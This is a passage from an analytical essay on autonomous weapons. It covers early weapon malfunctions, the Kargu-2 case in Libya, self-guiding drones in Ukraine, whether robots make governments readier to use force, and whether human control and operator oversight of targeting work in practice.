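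In 2009, Sharkey predicted that for the next 25 years robots would at best resemble the BLU-108, an American bomb that releases four small warheads with heat and laser sensors. The warheads can pick out a hot object of a certain height, but over a city they would attack buses and cars. Software can already do much better with vehicles, since it can tell one type from another. But these tests did not measure whether a model can tell a fighter from a civilian, or a surrendering soldier from one who is still fighting, which was the ability Sharkey doubted most.

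### Two early malfunctions

A machine can also kill the wrong people without misidentifying anyone. On 12 October 2007, a twin-barrelled 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers during an exercise at Lohatlha in the Northern Cape. Lin and colleagues described the accident as the failure of a "semi-autonomous robotic cannon", and others have cited it as an early case of a robot killing soldiers on its own side.

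Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007) relayed an early account in which a computerised gun swung wildly, sprayed hundreds of shells and emptied its magazines while an officer tried to stop it. Three days later, the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, told parliament that the gun had fired a single burst lasting an eighth of a second, just after technicians had repaired it, according to Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007). Eight guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, on the unit's first day using live ammunition in the exercise. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, reported that the gun turned 90 degrees to the left and fired eight shells in two seconds. That turn would have pointed it along the line of guns.

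In January 2008, Lekota announced that a military board of inquiry had blamed a mechanical failure. The connection between the gun's hand-operated drive and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. Semono (2008) reports in *Lekota* that the board found broken pins in 10 of the army's 48 guns of this type. The same part had failed in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. Lekota said 15 people were injured, one more than Lin and colleagues had reported.

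The police also ruled out software and negligence as causes. Richard Young, who ran a defence technology company, disagreed about negligence, saying the available information suggested that nobody had fitted the end-stops, which keep the gun from turning outside a set arc. None of the reported findings suggest that the gun had selected a target, so the accident is better evidence about maintenance than about machine judgement. It also complicates the first-generation problem, because another army had already met this fault and the warning did not get through.

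The accounts of the SWORDS robots conflict more. The US Army sent three of them to Iraq in the summer of 2007. In April 2008, Popular Mechanics reported that the Army had pulled them off the battlefield. It quoted Kevin Fahey, the Army official in charge of ground combat systems, as saying "the gun started moving when it was not intended to move". Fahey then told Danger Room that the robots were still deployed, as reported in *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)* (2008).

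The manufacturer, Foster-Miller, called the story an urban legend but admitted to three uncommanded movements, all before the robot passed a safety certification in 2006. One came from a loose wire and another from a broken solder joint. In the third, the motor overheated and shut down during a long test on a steep slope, and the robot slid backwards. Magnuson reported in *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight* that Army leaders had kept the robots behind sandbags in fixed positions. Fahey said that the gun had never fired by itself but that "everybody lost confidence in it". He added that the Army had developed the robot in a hurry, without thorough engineering.

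According to Shay's *Pandora's Box* (2010), the Army never publicly explained exactly what had happened. An official in the Army's robotics office said that soldiers had used SWORDS for surveillance and guard duty but had not fired its gun in combat. Sharkey repeats a different explanation that special forces soldiers gave for its absence from the streets. They called it the "Taliban Re-supply Vehicle" because an enemy could tip it over and take the gun.

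According to all these accounts, no SWORDS robot shot anyone by mistake, and none of them supports the story that the robots aimed at friendly soldiers in Iraq. The accounts differ on whether the movements that worried the Army came before or after certification. Because a soldier chose every target, SWORDS provides no evidence about whether a robot could choose targets lawfully.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

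The first widely reported case of an autonomous weapon hunting people came from Libya in 2020. The internationally recognised government in Tripoli, with Turkish support, was driving back the forces of General Khalifa Haftar. UN investigators told the Security Council in *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating fighters. The weapons they named included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target and explodes. A person can fly it, or it can steer itself by recognising objects in its camera images.

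News outlets reported that a robot might have killed people without human orders for the first time, but the UN panel's wording does not confirm most of that. *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time*, published by The Independent, quotes the panel as saying that unmanned aircraft "or" autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 carried out the attacks, so a pilot may have directed some or all of them. The panel also wrote that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets" without a data link to an operator, which describes what the weapons could do but does not establish that anyone used them that way.

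The panel reported "significant casualties" among Haftar's forces but did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. It attributed the casualties to the drones and autonomous weapons together, according to ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* reports that investigators found the remains of a Kargu-2. The remains show that the weapon was in Libya but not who or what was controlling it. Witnesses would not have known either, because, as UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* notes, an autonomous drone looks the same as one flown by a human pilot.

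Zachary Kallenborn, who studies military drones, warned at the time that machine-learning software could not effectively tell a farmer from a soldier, according to Middle East Eye's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya*. An army may lawfully attack retreating soldiers but not surrendering ones. A drone that chased people along a road, as reported, would also have had to tell these two groups apart, and the UN panel's account does not indicate whether the Kargu-2 could.

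### Self-guiding drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides much better evidence about whether drones can hit the targets people choose. The pilot of a small attack drone normally steers it by radio while watching video from its camera. The radio link often fails in the last few hundred metres because the drone drops behind trees or buildings, or the enemy jams the signal. If the drone has self-guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen before the link fails. The software then tracks the target across video frames and steers the drone into it, even without the link.

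In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar (2025) estimated that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent, and that units often needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The estimates are consistent, since a 15 per cent success rate means nearly seven drones per hit and a 75 per cent rate means fewer than two. However, they are estimates from the field, and pilots, weather and jamming vary between attacks.

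The gain in accuracy may benefit civilians, because a drone that misses still comes down somewhere with its explosive. But the figures measure only whether the drone hit the object the pilot had marked, not whether that object was a lawful target. The pilot judged the target's status and the likely harm to bystanders moments before the software took over. The simplest version of the software can follow an object without identifying it, so it could follow an ambulance as easily as a tank.

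Heller (2023) wrote that both sides in Ukraine had used weapons with a fully autonomous mode. Russia's Lancet circles an area that its operators have chosen and then attacks a "preselected target" without further human action. Ukraine's Punisher can attack without human intervention when it works with a small companion drone. If a person has selected the Lancet's target in advance, its success depends mainly on finding and recognising an object, and the operator remains responsible for judging whether the target is lawful.

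Self-guidance lets a drone finish its attack after jamming cuts the radio link, but the pilot can then no longer call it off if a family car stops beside the target. The software may also lose its target and lock onto something else. Sharkey warned of this danger in 2009, a year after the US Air Force asked industry for small guided warheads that could "reacquire" a moving target. If a truck overtook a school bus, he said, the warhead might pick up the bus. Both armies in Ukraine also fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot affect and which keeps the pilot in control until impact. However, the fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

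Decoys can fool human commanders as well as software. In August 2022, The Washington Post reported that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles after Russian drones spotted the copies and passed on their positions. Other tricks are aimed at machines. Russia put car tyres on the wings of parked bombers, and Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that this made it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise an aircraft.

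An attack on a wooden decoy launcher in an empty field wastes a missile but breaks no law. In Sharkey's objection to Canning, the decoy stands on a school roof, where the danger to civilians is greater. A weapon that recognises launchers by their shape might work as designed and destroy the school. Canning had foreseen that enemies would try to trick armed robots into killing the wrong people, and he wanted the robots to record their sensor data so that an army could prove the trickery afterwards.

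## Whether combat robots make it easier to use force

A more accurate weapon can still kill more people in total if governments use it more often. In their 2008 study, Lin and colleagues raised the worry that leaders whose soldiers are safe may fight when they would otherwise have negotiated or done nothing.

The worry is that armed robots could make it easier for leaders to start a war, order a small strike that is not meant to lead to one, or escalate a crisis after the two sides have clashed. The robots need not affect all of these decisions in the same way. A drone, for example, could make small strikes more common while making any one of them less likely to grow into a war.

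### Four costs that robots reduce

Of the consequences of using force, critics most often discuss the deaths of a country's own soldiers. Sharkey wrote that "body-bag politics" had been a major inhibitor of American military action since the Vietnam War. He referred to the "Dover test", which concerns how much the number of dead harms a government's chances of re-election. The test is named after the air force base in Delaware where the bodies of American soldiers arrive. Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, note that public support fell as casualties rose in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan, and that an enemy could shoot down every American drone without killing anyone.

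Robots may also reduce public scrutiny because they replace soldiers, who write home and talk to reporters. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) argues that having fewer people on the battlefield makes it harder for journalists and civilian officials to oversee a war and easier for armies to hide war crimes. Müller expected the opposite, because robots record what they do, but the armed forces keep the recordings and usually decide who sees them.

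Combat robots also make attacks cheaper. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) puts the price of the MC-12, a crewed American reconnaissance plane, at $17 million and that of a similarly capable Predator at just over $4 million. The gap overstates the saving, since a Predator also needs pilots, support staff and ground stations. But drones need fewer bases near the fighting, so a government depends less on allies who may want concessions in return.

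Finally, a government can more easily deny an attack or a loss when there is no pilot for the enemy to capture and show on television. The remains of a Kargu-2 found in Libya did not show who or what had been controlling it.

### What autonomy adds to remote control

Remote control already protects a Predator crew in Nevada. The crew would be no safer if the aircraft chose its own targets, so autonomy would save few additional lives with this kind of drone. But the pilots of small attack drones in Ukraine often work within a few kilometres of the front, where the enemy hunts them. Autonomy could let them move back or reduce the number of pilots needed.

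| Cost of using force | What remote control changes | What autonomy could add |
|---|---|---|
| Own casualties | Pilots can work far from the fighting | Fewer operators near the front |
| Public scrutiny | Fewer soldiers and reporters see the fighting | No pilot who could testify about a particular attack |
| Money | Cheaper aircraft and fewer forward bases | One person can launch many machines |
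| Exposure | No pilot to capture | Fewer radio signals that lead back to an operator |

The need for operators limits how many remotely controlled drones an army can use at once. Sharkey pointed out that one soldier cannot steer several robots, and that the American armed forces wanted autonomy partly so that one soldier could start a large attack. A US Air Force plan for 2009 to 2047 described a swarm of aircraft commanded by a single pilot. With such a swarm, the limit would be how many machines a country could build.

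Autonomy also changes which opponents a government can attack with few losses. According to Walsh and Schulzke, drones reduce an attacker's losses most against opponents who cannot shoot them down or easily hit back, such as many of the militant groups the United States has attacked with drones since 2002. Autonomy may matter more in conflicts between states, where an army can jam a drone's radio link, than in campaigns against insurgents, where remote control works well.

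### A model of the decision to attack

A simple model shows how much a fall in casualties could matter. Suppose a leader attacks only if

chance of success × benefit > cost in lives + other costs

All the quantities are in the same units, which measure how much the leader cares about each result. Loss of life counts only deaths on the leader's own side. If the benefit is 100, the loss of life 60 and the other losses 20, the leader needs a chance of success above 80 per cent. If robots cut the loss of life to 10, a chance above 30 per cent is enough.

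If the leader had 100 opportunities to attack, with chances of success spread evenly from zero to 100 per cent, he or she would take 20 of them before the change and 70 after it. About two of the 20 attacks would fail, compared with about 25 of the 70, because the leader now accepts worse odds. Yet the country's own total loss of life would fall from 1,200 units to 700, so voters might reasonably think the robots had made war less deadly.

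If each attack killed as many people on the other side as before, their deaths would rise to three and a half times the earlier number. Each attack would have to kill over 70 per cent fewer people to cancel the increase. Real opportunities to attack are not spread evenly across the range of chances of success. If nearly all of them had a chance above 80 per cent or below 30 per cent, using robots would change few decisions about whether to attack.

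The same reasoning applies to small strikes and to autonomy:

| Attack | Benefit | Cost in lives | Other costs | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, with soldiers | 100 | 60 | 20 | 80% |
| Large, with remotely controlled robots | 100 | 10 | 20 | 30% |
| Large, with autonomous robots | 100 | 10 | 5 | 15% |
| Small, with a crewed aircraft | 10 | 12 | 2 | Never worthwhile |
| Small, with a drone | 10 | 0 | 2 | 20% |

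With these invented numbers, a leader would not risk a crew on the small strike even if success were certain, but would find it attractive with a drone even at poor odds. More generally, robots may have their greatest effect on decisions about targets that nobody would previously have thought worth attacking.

Autonomy can also raise the chance of success. According to the estimates from Ukraine, autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from below 30 per cent to far above it. This would change the decision of a leader who requires at least a 30 per cent chance of success.

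### Retaliation, imitation and threats

The figures so far leave out retaliation. If the victim of the large remotely controlled attack is certain to retaliate and cause harm worth 50, the leader needs an 80 per cent chance of success, the same as with soldiers. If the chance of retaliation is 50 per cent, the leader needs a 55 per cent chance of success. Robots therefore lower the barrier to using force most when the people under attack cannot retaliate.

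An opponent with the same robots can retaliate without risking its own soldiers, which makes retaliation more likely. For this reason, Sharkey thought a period of risk-free war might be short, and quoted Canning's warning that Americans could soon be "facing our own distorted image on the battlefield". If both sides have these robots, the barrier to using force might return, or they might trade small strikes that neither considers worth a war.

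Reducing the losses expected from an attack can also prevent fighting by making threats more credible. A leader with a 60 per cent chance of gaining 100 from an attack can expect an average gain of 60, before losses. A threat to attack is therefore a bluff if the expected losses are 80. If they fall to 30, the leader would benefit from attacking, and an opponent who knows this may give way.

Political scientists describe the choice between war and settlement using what Walsh and Schulzke call a "bargaining range", the set of settlements that both sides prefer to war. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning it, and a war would cost each state 30. War is then worth 20 to each, so both would prefer any settlement that gives the first state between 20 and 80. If drones cut the first state's cost to 5, war is worth 45 to it, and the range shrinks to 45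 to 80.

The two states can still avoid war, although on terms that favour the one with drones, but they have less room for error. If the second state wrongly believes that its rival has only a 10 per cent chance of winning, it will concede at most 40. The state with drones would have accepted that before it had them, but now it would rather fight.

A government that threatens force without risking a crew may show little resolve. *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more* (Military Times, 2019) describes a wargame in which players could send a B-2 bomber or an uncrewed aircraft with similar characteristics. Some chose the bomber because it showed "skin in the game", and many teams asked to send both. A drone makes the threat of a single strike believable, but risking a crew is better evidence that a government would accept losses in a longer fight.

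### The comparison with armour and medicine

Lin and colleagues raised the problem that robots could make it easier to go to war, but doubted that this was a good reason to reject them. They pointed out that body armour and battlefield medicine also make war less deadly, and nobody wants to give those up. Taken to the extreme, the argument implies that armies should fight as brutally as possible, with primitive weapons and no armour, so that leaders go to war only as a last resort. They called this "counterintuitive at best and dangerously foolish at worst", particularly since rival countries would be unlikely to do the same.

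A technology is not wrong merely because it makes war easier, but how much easier it makes war matters. In the model, if better medicine saved a quarter of the soldiers who would have died, the figure for lives lost would fall from 60 to 45, and the leader would need a 65 per cent chance of success, compared with 30 per cent with robots. Medicine also saves lives without taking any, and the law of war requires armies to treat wounded enemies as well. A person can therefore consistently support both field hospitals and limits on armed robots.

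Another reply comes from just war theory. Lin and colleagues cite Asaro, the philosopher who co-founded Sharkey's arms-control committee, on whether lower barriers would violate the rules on going to war, which concern such things as a war's cause and whether there is an alternative to fighting. A war that meets these rules does not become unjust because fewer of one side's soldiers die in it. Fear of casualties can also stop a government from fighting for a good cause. After 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu in 1993, the United States was reluctant to send troops anywhere in Africa, and it did little to stop the genocide in Rwanda the next year.

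Leaders judge their own causes, and most decide in their own favour. The prospect of casualties is a crude barrier that stops some good wars as well as bad ones, but it does not depend on a leader's honesty. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* proposes keeping this barrier by requiring a significant human presence on the battlefield. That would leave soldiers at risk, much as in the extreme case that Lin and colleagues thought absurd. A legislature could restore part of the barrier without endangering its own soldiers by requiring a vote before a drone campaign, as it might before sending troops.

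Robots may also shift the danger from a country's soldiers to its civilians. Sharkey cites the legal scholar Paul Kahn's suggestion that a country fighting without risk to its soldiers exposes its own population to terrorism, since an enemy who cannot reach the soldiers looks for other targets. The country would then still lose some lives, but a leader might overlook this because a bombing years later is hard to trace to a particular strike. The size of this effect is uncertain, because Sharkey gives no figures and terrorists also attack the civilians of countries that send soldiers.

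The leader's calculation includes foreign civilians only if their deaths cause political trouble. Sharkey observed that people who say robot weapons save lives implicitly mean the lives of their own soldiers and allies. Kahn compared riskless war to policing, which has stricter rules. Police may not accept the deaths of bystanders as collateral damage, and they may use force only against people who are demonstrably guilty of something. On this view, an army that takes no risks loses part of its justification for killing enemy soldiers, who are lawful targets whether or not they have done anything wrong.

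### Survey experiments on public support

If casualties restrain leaders through public opinion, people should be more willing to support a military operation when drones carry it out. Researchers test this by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of the same story. Walsh described an early experiment in The American Prospect. He recruited 1,248 Americans online and had each of them read an invented news report about planned strikes on terrorists. Walsh and Schulzke later ran a series of such experiments with the polling company YouGov for their book, and concluded that drones had "important but nuanced effects" on support for force.

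Walsh then found a possible flaw in the method. Participants who read that a government is sending drones may assume that the mission is too dangerous for soldiers, or imagine a different kind of conflict. The drone and ground-troop groups would then be picturing different situations as well as different weapons. To prevent this, McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, led participants to believe that the weather had determined the choice between drones and ground troops. In three experiments, support for military action did not differ between drones and ground troops.

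This is serious evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that drones make a proposed operation more popular from the start, but weaker evidence about what happens later. Survey respondents judge an operation before anyone has died in it, whereas public support for the wars in Vietnam and Iraq fell as deaths accumulated. Drones could prevent that decline without changing initial support, which would help leaders continue wars more than start them.

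Leaders may also behave differently from survey respondents. Lin-Greenberg cites research finding that presidents and national security officials, as well as the public, are more willing to deploy drones than crewed aircraft. This preference between aircraft does not establish that they would have stayed out of the conflict without drones.

Experiments on autonomous weapons mostly test whether people accept the weapons, not whether the weapons make it easier to use force. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes one such experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected support in similar ways across the four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Overall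 support was highest in China.

This suggests that autonomy could raise one barrier to using force while lowering others. A government that sends autonomous weapons instead of soldiers has fewer casualties of its own to explain, but it may have to explain why it trusted the weapons. In the model, this lowers the cost in lives and raises the other costs.

But people may blame the humans involved less when a machine makes a mistake. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three experiments on a representative sample of Americans that varied how much the machine did by itself. When a mistake killed civilians, respondents blamed the drone's operator less as the machine's autonomy increased. Their trust in the system's reliability hardly changed. Civilian deaths become less politically damaging if the blame disappears, but possibly more damaging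 if it moves to the minister who bought the drones.

Public support for force may also depend on what people know about the victims. Lushenko (2025), *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, describes two earlier studies of American drone strikes in which Lushenko and his co-authors varied details such as a target's skin colour, sex and location. Support was highest among respondents who received none of these details. That fits the concern about scrutiny, since a strike on an anonymous target is easier to approve. Lushenko also notes that nobody had yet tested the common claim that drones increase support for force by dehumanising their targets.

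### Wargames about lost drones

The best evidence on escalation suggests that drones make leaders more restrained. Lin-Greenberg randomly assigned 28 people with American military experience to seven teams. Each team acted as a planning cell at an air operations centre and had 30 minutes to recommend a response after a fictional state, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring US ally. Lin-Greenberg told four teams that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone and three that it was an MC-12 whose crew of four had died.

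None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, but all three that lost a crew did. The drone teams proposed measures such as a diplomatic protest, fighter escorts for later flights, or a show of force near the border. One Army officer said, "We are not going to war over a Predator," and joked about where to bury the survivors. On the teams that lost a crew, a colonel announced that "the gloves are off", and two of these teams decided to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies, although they knew this could widen the conflict.

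Seven teams is a small sample, but the split is unlikely to be due to chance. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three teams would have called for strikes anyway, the probability that they would be exactly the three with a crewed aircraft is one in 35.

In the games, the loss of the crewed aircraft also killed four people, so the results alone can't show whether players were responding to the loss of a crewed aircraft or to the deaths. Lin-Greenberg therefore surveyed 158 American military officers and varied whether the pilot had been killed, captured or rescued. The officers chose among five responses, ranging from doing nothing to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose stronger responses to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even when the pilot survived.

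All the participants were American, however, and they were advising a commander instead of facing voters. No opposing team played Katunia, so the games did not test whether a mild response would have calmed the crisis or encouraged another attack. Several players worried that it would encourage one, and one drone team threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated losses could exhaust a government's patience, especially if it owns few drones.

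Restraint after a loss also gives the other side a reason to attack. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone than its crewed aircraft. According to Seed Daily, he has since written that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", meaning that states can clash over machines without entering a wider conflict.

Whether drones make war less likely depends on how many clashes occur and how likely each one is to escalate. If drones doubled the number of clashes and halved the chance that each one escalated, the number of escalating clashes would stay the same. The wargames support a large fall in the chance of escalation, but they cannot show how much the number of clashes has risen.

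### Libya in 2011 and Iran in 2019

Two American decisions illustrate both effects. A president treated the fact that few or no Americans were in danger as a reason to continue an air campaign in one case and not to start one in the other.

Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, an American president who sends forces into "hostilities" without authorisation from Congress must end their involvement after 60 days. As this limit approached during the 2011 intervention in Libya, the Obama administration argued that the American operations did not amount to hostilities. Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration’s Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution* lists the administration's four reasons: the mission was limited and supported NATO, American forces faced little danger, there was little risk of escalation, and the military means, which included strikes by Predator drones,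 were limited. The absence of American ground troops was central to the second and third reasons.

The Justice Department's own Office of Legal Counsel disagreed, and so did a bipartisan majority of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The operations continued anyway, but drones were only part of the reason, because American aircraft were also attacking Libyan air defences and the UN Security Council backed the mission. The case is also about continuing a campaign, so it does not show that the United States would have stayed out of Libya without drones.

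On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth about $130 million. President Trump approved strikes in response and then called them off, saying they would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. "We had nobody in the drone," he said, adding that it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been aboard. The United States responded with a cyberattack instead. The World's *ladder theory part i* (2022) concludes that the incident did not lead to a wider war because the aircraft was a drone.

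Trump's explanation supports that reading, but a single case cannot show what he would have done if a pilot had died. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing all 31 people on board, the United States sent a large naval force to the area but did not strike. Lin-Greenberg uses a closer comparison, between Russia's responses to two Turkish attacks. When Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, Russia publicly ignored it. After Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet the following month, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

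The Libyan argument returned in a broader form in 2025. On 2 September the Trump administration began attacking boats that it said were smuggling drugs in the Caribbean and the Pacific. By 2 November, according to Just Security, it had carried out 15 strikes and killed 65 people. As the 60-day limit approached, an official told the Washington Examiner that these were not hostilities, because most of the strikes were by drones launched from ships too far away for the boats' crews to endanger any Americans.

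The safety of American forces was one consideration among several in 2011, but nearly the whole argument in 2025. Earlier presidents had reported long-range strikes to Congress as hostilities even when Americans faced little risk, as with the 1998 cruise missile attacks on Afghanistan and Sudan. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, told the Daily Herald that the new position was "a wild claim of executive authority", because it would exempt any strike on people who cannot shoot back.

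The boat strikes are the clearest recent example of a political limit failing to restrain small attacks because the attacker's forces are safe. The drones may have mattered more to the legal argument than to the decision to attack, since crewed aircraft could have hit the same boats at little risk. The dispute was still going on at the end of 2026. On 1 December, Melissa Bert, a retired Coast Guard rear admiral, argued in *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea* (2026) that Congress could use the annual defence bill to end the killings.

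There is much less evidence that robots lead governments to start large wars. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 with well over 100,000 soldiers, so the prospect of heavy losses did not stop it. The restraint of 2019 did not last either. In February 2026, Trump ordered an attack on Iran without congressional approval (Mascaro, 2026, *War powers debate intensifies after Trump orders attack on Iran without approval*).

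## Whether human control works in practice

A person who must approve each attack can also refuse it, but an operator who cannot tell a good target from a bad one, or who has ten seconds to decide, has that power only in name. Campaigners for a ban and many governments that oppose one say that people should stay in control. How much this protects people depends on what they mean by control and on how operators behave when a machine advises them.

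### Meaningful human control

The British campaign group Article 36 made the phrase "meaningful human control" prominent. In an April 2013 paper on British policy, the group called for a duty in international law to keep individual attacks under such control. Britain had already said that people would always control its weapons, and the group wanted that promise to have substance. In a briefing for members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) said that control had to be more than following a computer's instructions to press a button.

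Campaigners soon included the phrase in their definition of fully autonomous weapons. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memo to CCW delegates by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC), described them as weapons that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control. Under that definition, nobody can say which weapons a ban covers without first settling what makes control meaningful.

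Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, started from "guidance control", an idea in the philosophical debate about free will. On this view, people are responsible for an act if it came from a process of their own that responds to reasons, even if they could not have done otherwise. They turned this idea into two conditions that a machine must meet to stay under human control.

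The first condition, which they call tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Suppose a commander wants to destroy a gun but would hold fire if an ambulance pulled up beside it. A drone that turns away from the ambulance tracks the commander's reasons, but one that only follows a patch of pixels does not, even though a pilot chose the patch.

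The second condition, tracing, requires that people can trace what the system does to at least one person involved in designing or using it. That person must understand what the system can do and accept that others may rightly hold them responsible for its actions.

Neither condition requires anyone to approve each shot. A ship's captain who understands the Phalanx gun and switches it on in empty sea may meet both, but an officer who approves every target on a list without knowing how the software chose them may meet neither. The account's weakness is that both conditions come in degrees, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present them as necessary, not as sufficient. A drone that detects ambulances but not stretcher-bearers tracks some of its commander's reasons, and someone still has to decide whether that is enough.

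### What an inspector could check

An army can only enforce a standard that it can check. Four requirements cover most of what writers on human control have asked for.

| Requirement | What an inspector could check | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the target and its setting | What the operator saw, and how old the information was | The screen shows a name or symbol without the evidence for it |
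| Limits on area and duration | The boundary and expiry time, and whether the weapon obeys them | Civilians enter the area after launch |
| Time to judge | Time spent on each decision, and how often operators refuse | Targets arrive faster than anyone can examine them |
| Power to stop | Whether a stop order reaches the weapon in time, including under jamming | The radio link fails |

The rate at which operators reject targets is especially useful for judging human control. If software is wrong about 100 of every 1,000 targets and its operators reject only 10, they have let through at least 90 mistakes. In a real war the number of mistakes is usually unknown, but an army could add false targets to the queue during exercises and count how many its operators catch. Airport security services already test screeners this way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of harmless bags.

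Limits on area and duration matter because information about targets becomes outdated. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. In 20 minutes, a tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour could get anywhere within 10 kilometres, an area of more than 300 square kilometres, most of which the commander who approved the attack knew nothing about.

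In June 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee put several such requirements into its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), weapons would have to allow supervision, let an operator intervene or end the attack, and switch to manual control if something failed. They would also have to give the operator adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The draft would also create a register of failures and near misses, which would help with the first-generation problem because an army could learn from errors that killed nobody.

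According to the Arms Control Association, the requirements set no minimum time for each decision and no maximum number of machines per operator. The committee also wanted the Pentagon's testing office to check that the weapons work against adversaries who adapt, though the Pentagon had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it meant the rules to govern autonomous weapons without holding back their use.

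### The American formula

Since 2012 the United States has instead used the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Under Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, designers must let people exercise such judgment when they use force. The Pentagon reissued the directive with the same principle on 25 January 2023, according to The Cove, a website for the Australian army's professional education. That appears to be the latest published version. In mid-2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, according to Just Security, so a revision was due by the autumn.

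Article 36 asked for control over individual attacks, whereas the American directive requires judgement, which a commander can exercise hours before an attack by choosing the weapon, the place and the type of target. The directive therefore allows weapons that select their own targets, as long as they pass its reviews and tests. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, also requires weapons to perform reliably "under realistic conditions" and their users to take appropriate care.

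American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right amount of judgement changes with the setting. That is reasonable for Phalanx, which would be useless if a sailor had to approve each burst. But "appropriate" has no agreed definition, so an officer cannot tell from the reissued directive whether 20 seconds per target qualifies. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the directive had missed an opportunity to clarify the term.

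The Department of Defense directive also excludes mines, unarmed platforms and autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Software that draws up a list of people to bomb does not fire anything, so the last exclusion probably covers it, even if it has more influence over who dies than the bomb's guidance system.

### Why operators approve what machines suggest

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to about 97 per cent of the events that needed a response. Students with an aid that usually alerted them to these events caught only about 59 per cent of the ones it missed. When the aid wrongly prompted them to act, they did so about two times in three,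 although the gauges showed that the prompt was wrong and they knew the gauges were reliable.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a task closer to a military decision in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Many participants then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. People also deferred more to an adviser, human or AI, that the researchers had described as highly competent.

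If soldiers behave the same way, a short introduction to a targeting system could make its operators perform worse by moving them from suspicion to overconfidence. But the participants were members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers. Soldiers might check more carefully because lives are at stake, or less carefully because they are tired and under fire.

Even a careful operator can have too little time to judge each target when supervising many drones. Suppose one person supervises 20 drones, and each finds a possible target every ten minutes. The operator must then make two decisions a minute, with 30 seconds for each and no breaks. With 60 drones, the operator would have ten seconds for each decision. The American company Anduril advertises teams of autonomous systems "under the command of a single human operator".

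Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, and the company has marketed it with an operator on the loop. But in 2023 Anduril's chief executive said that the operator still had to approve each attack. As Just Security points out, military procedure can restrict a weapon that can technically act alone. An army short of operators in wartime could relax that procedure in a day.

An operator cannot control a weapon after losing the radio link to it. In Ukraine, for example, the pilot of a self-guiding drone chooses the target but cannot intervene once jamming cuts the link.

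### The Patriot and the Vincennes

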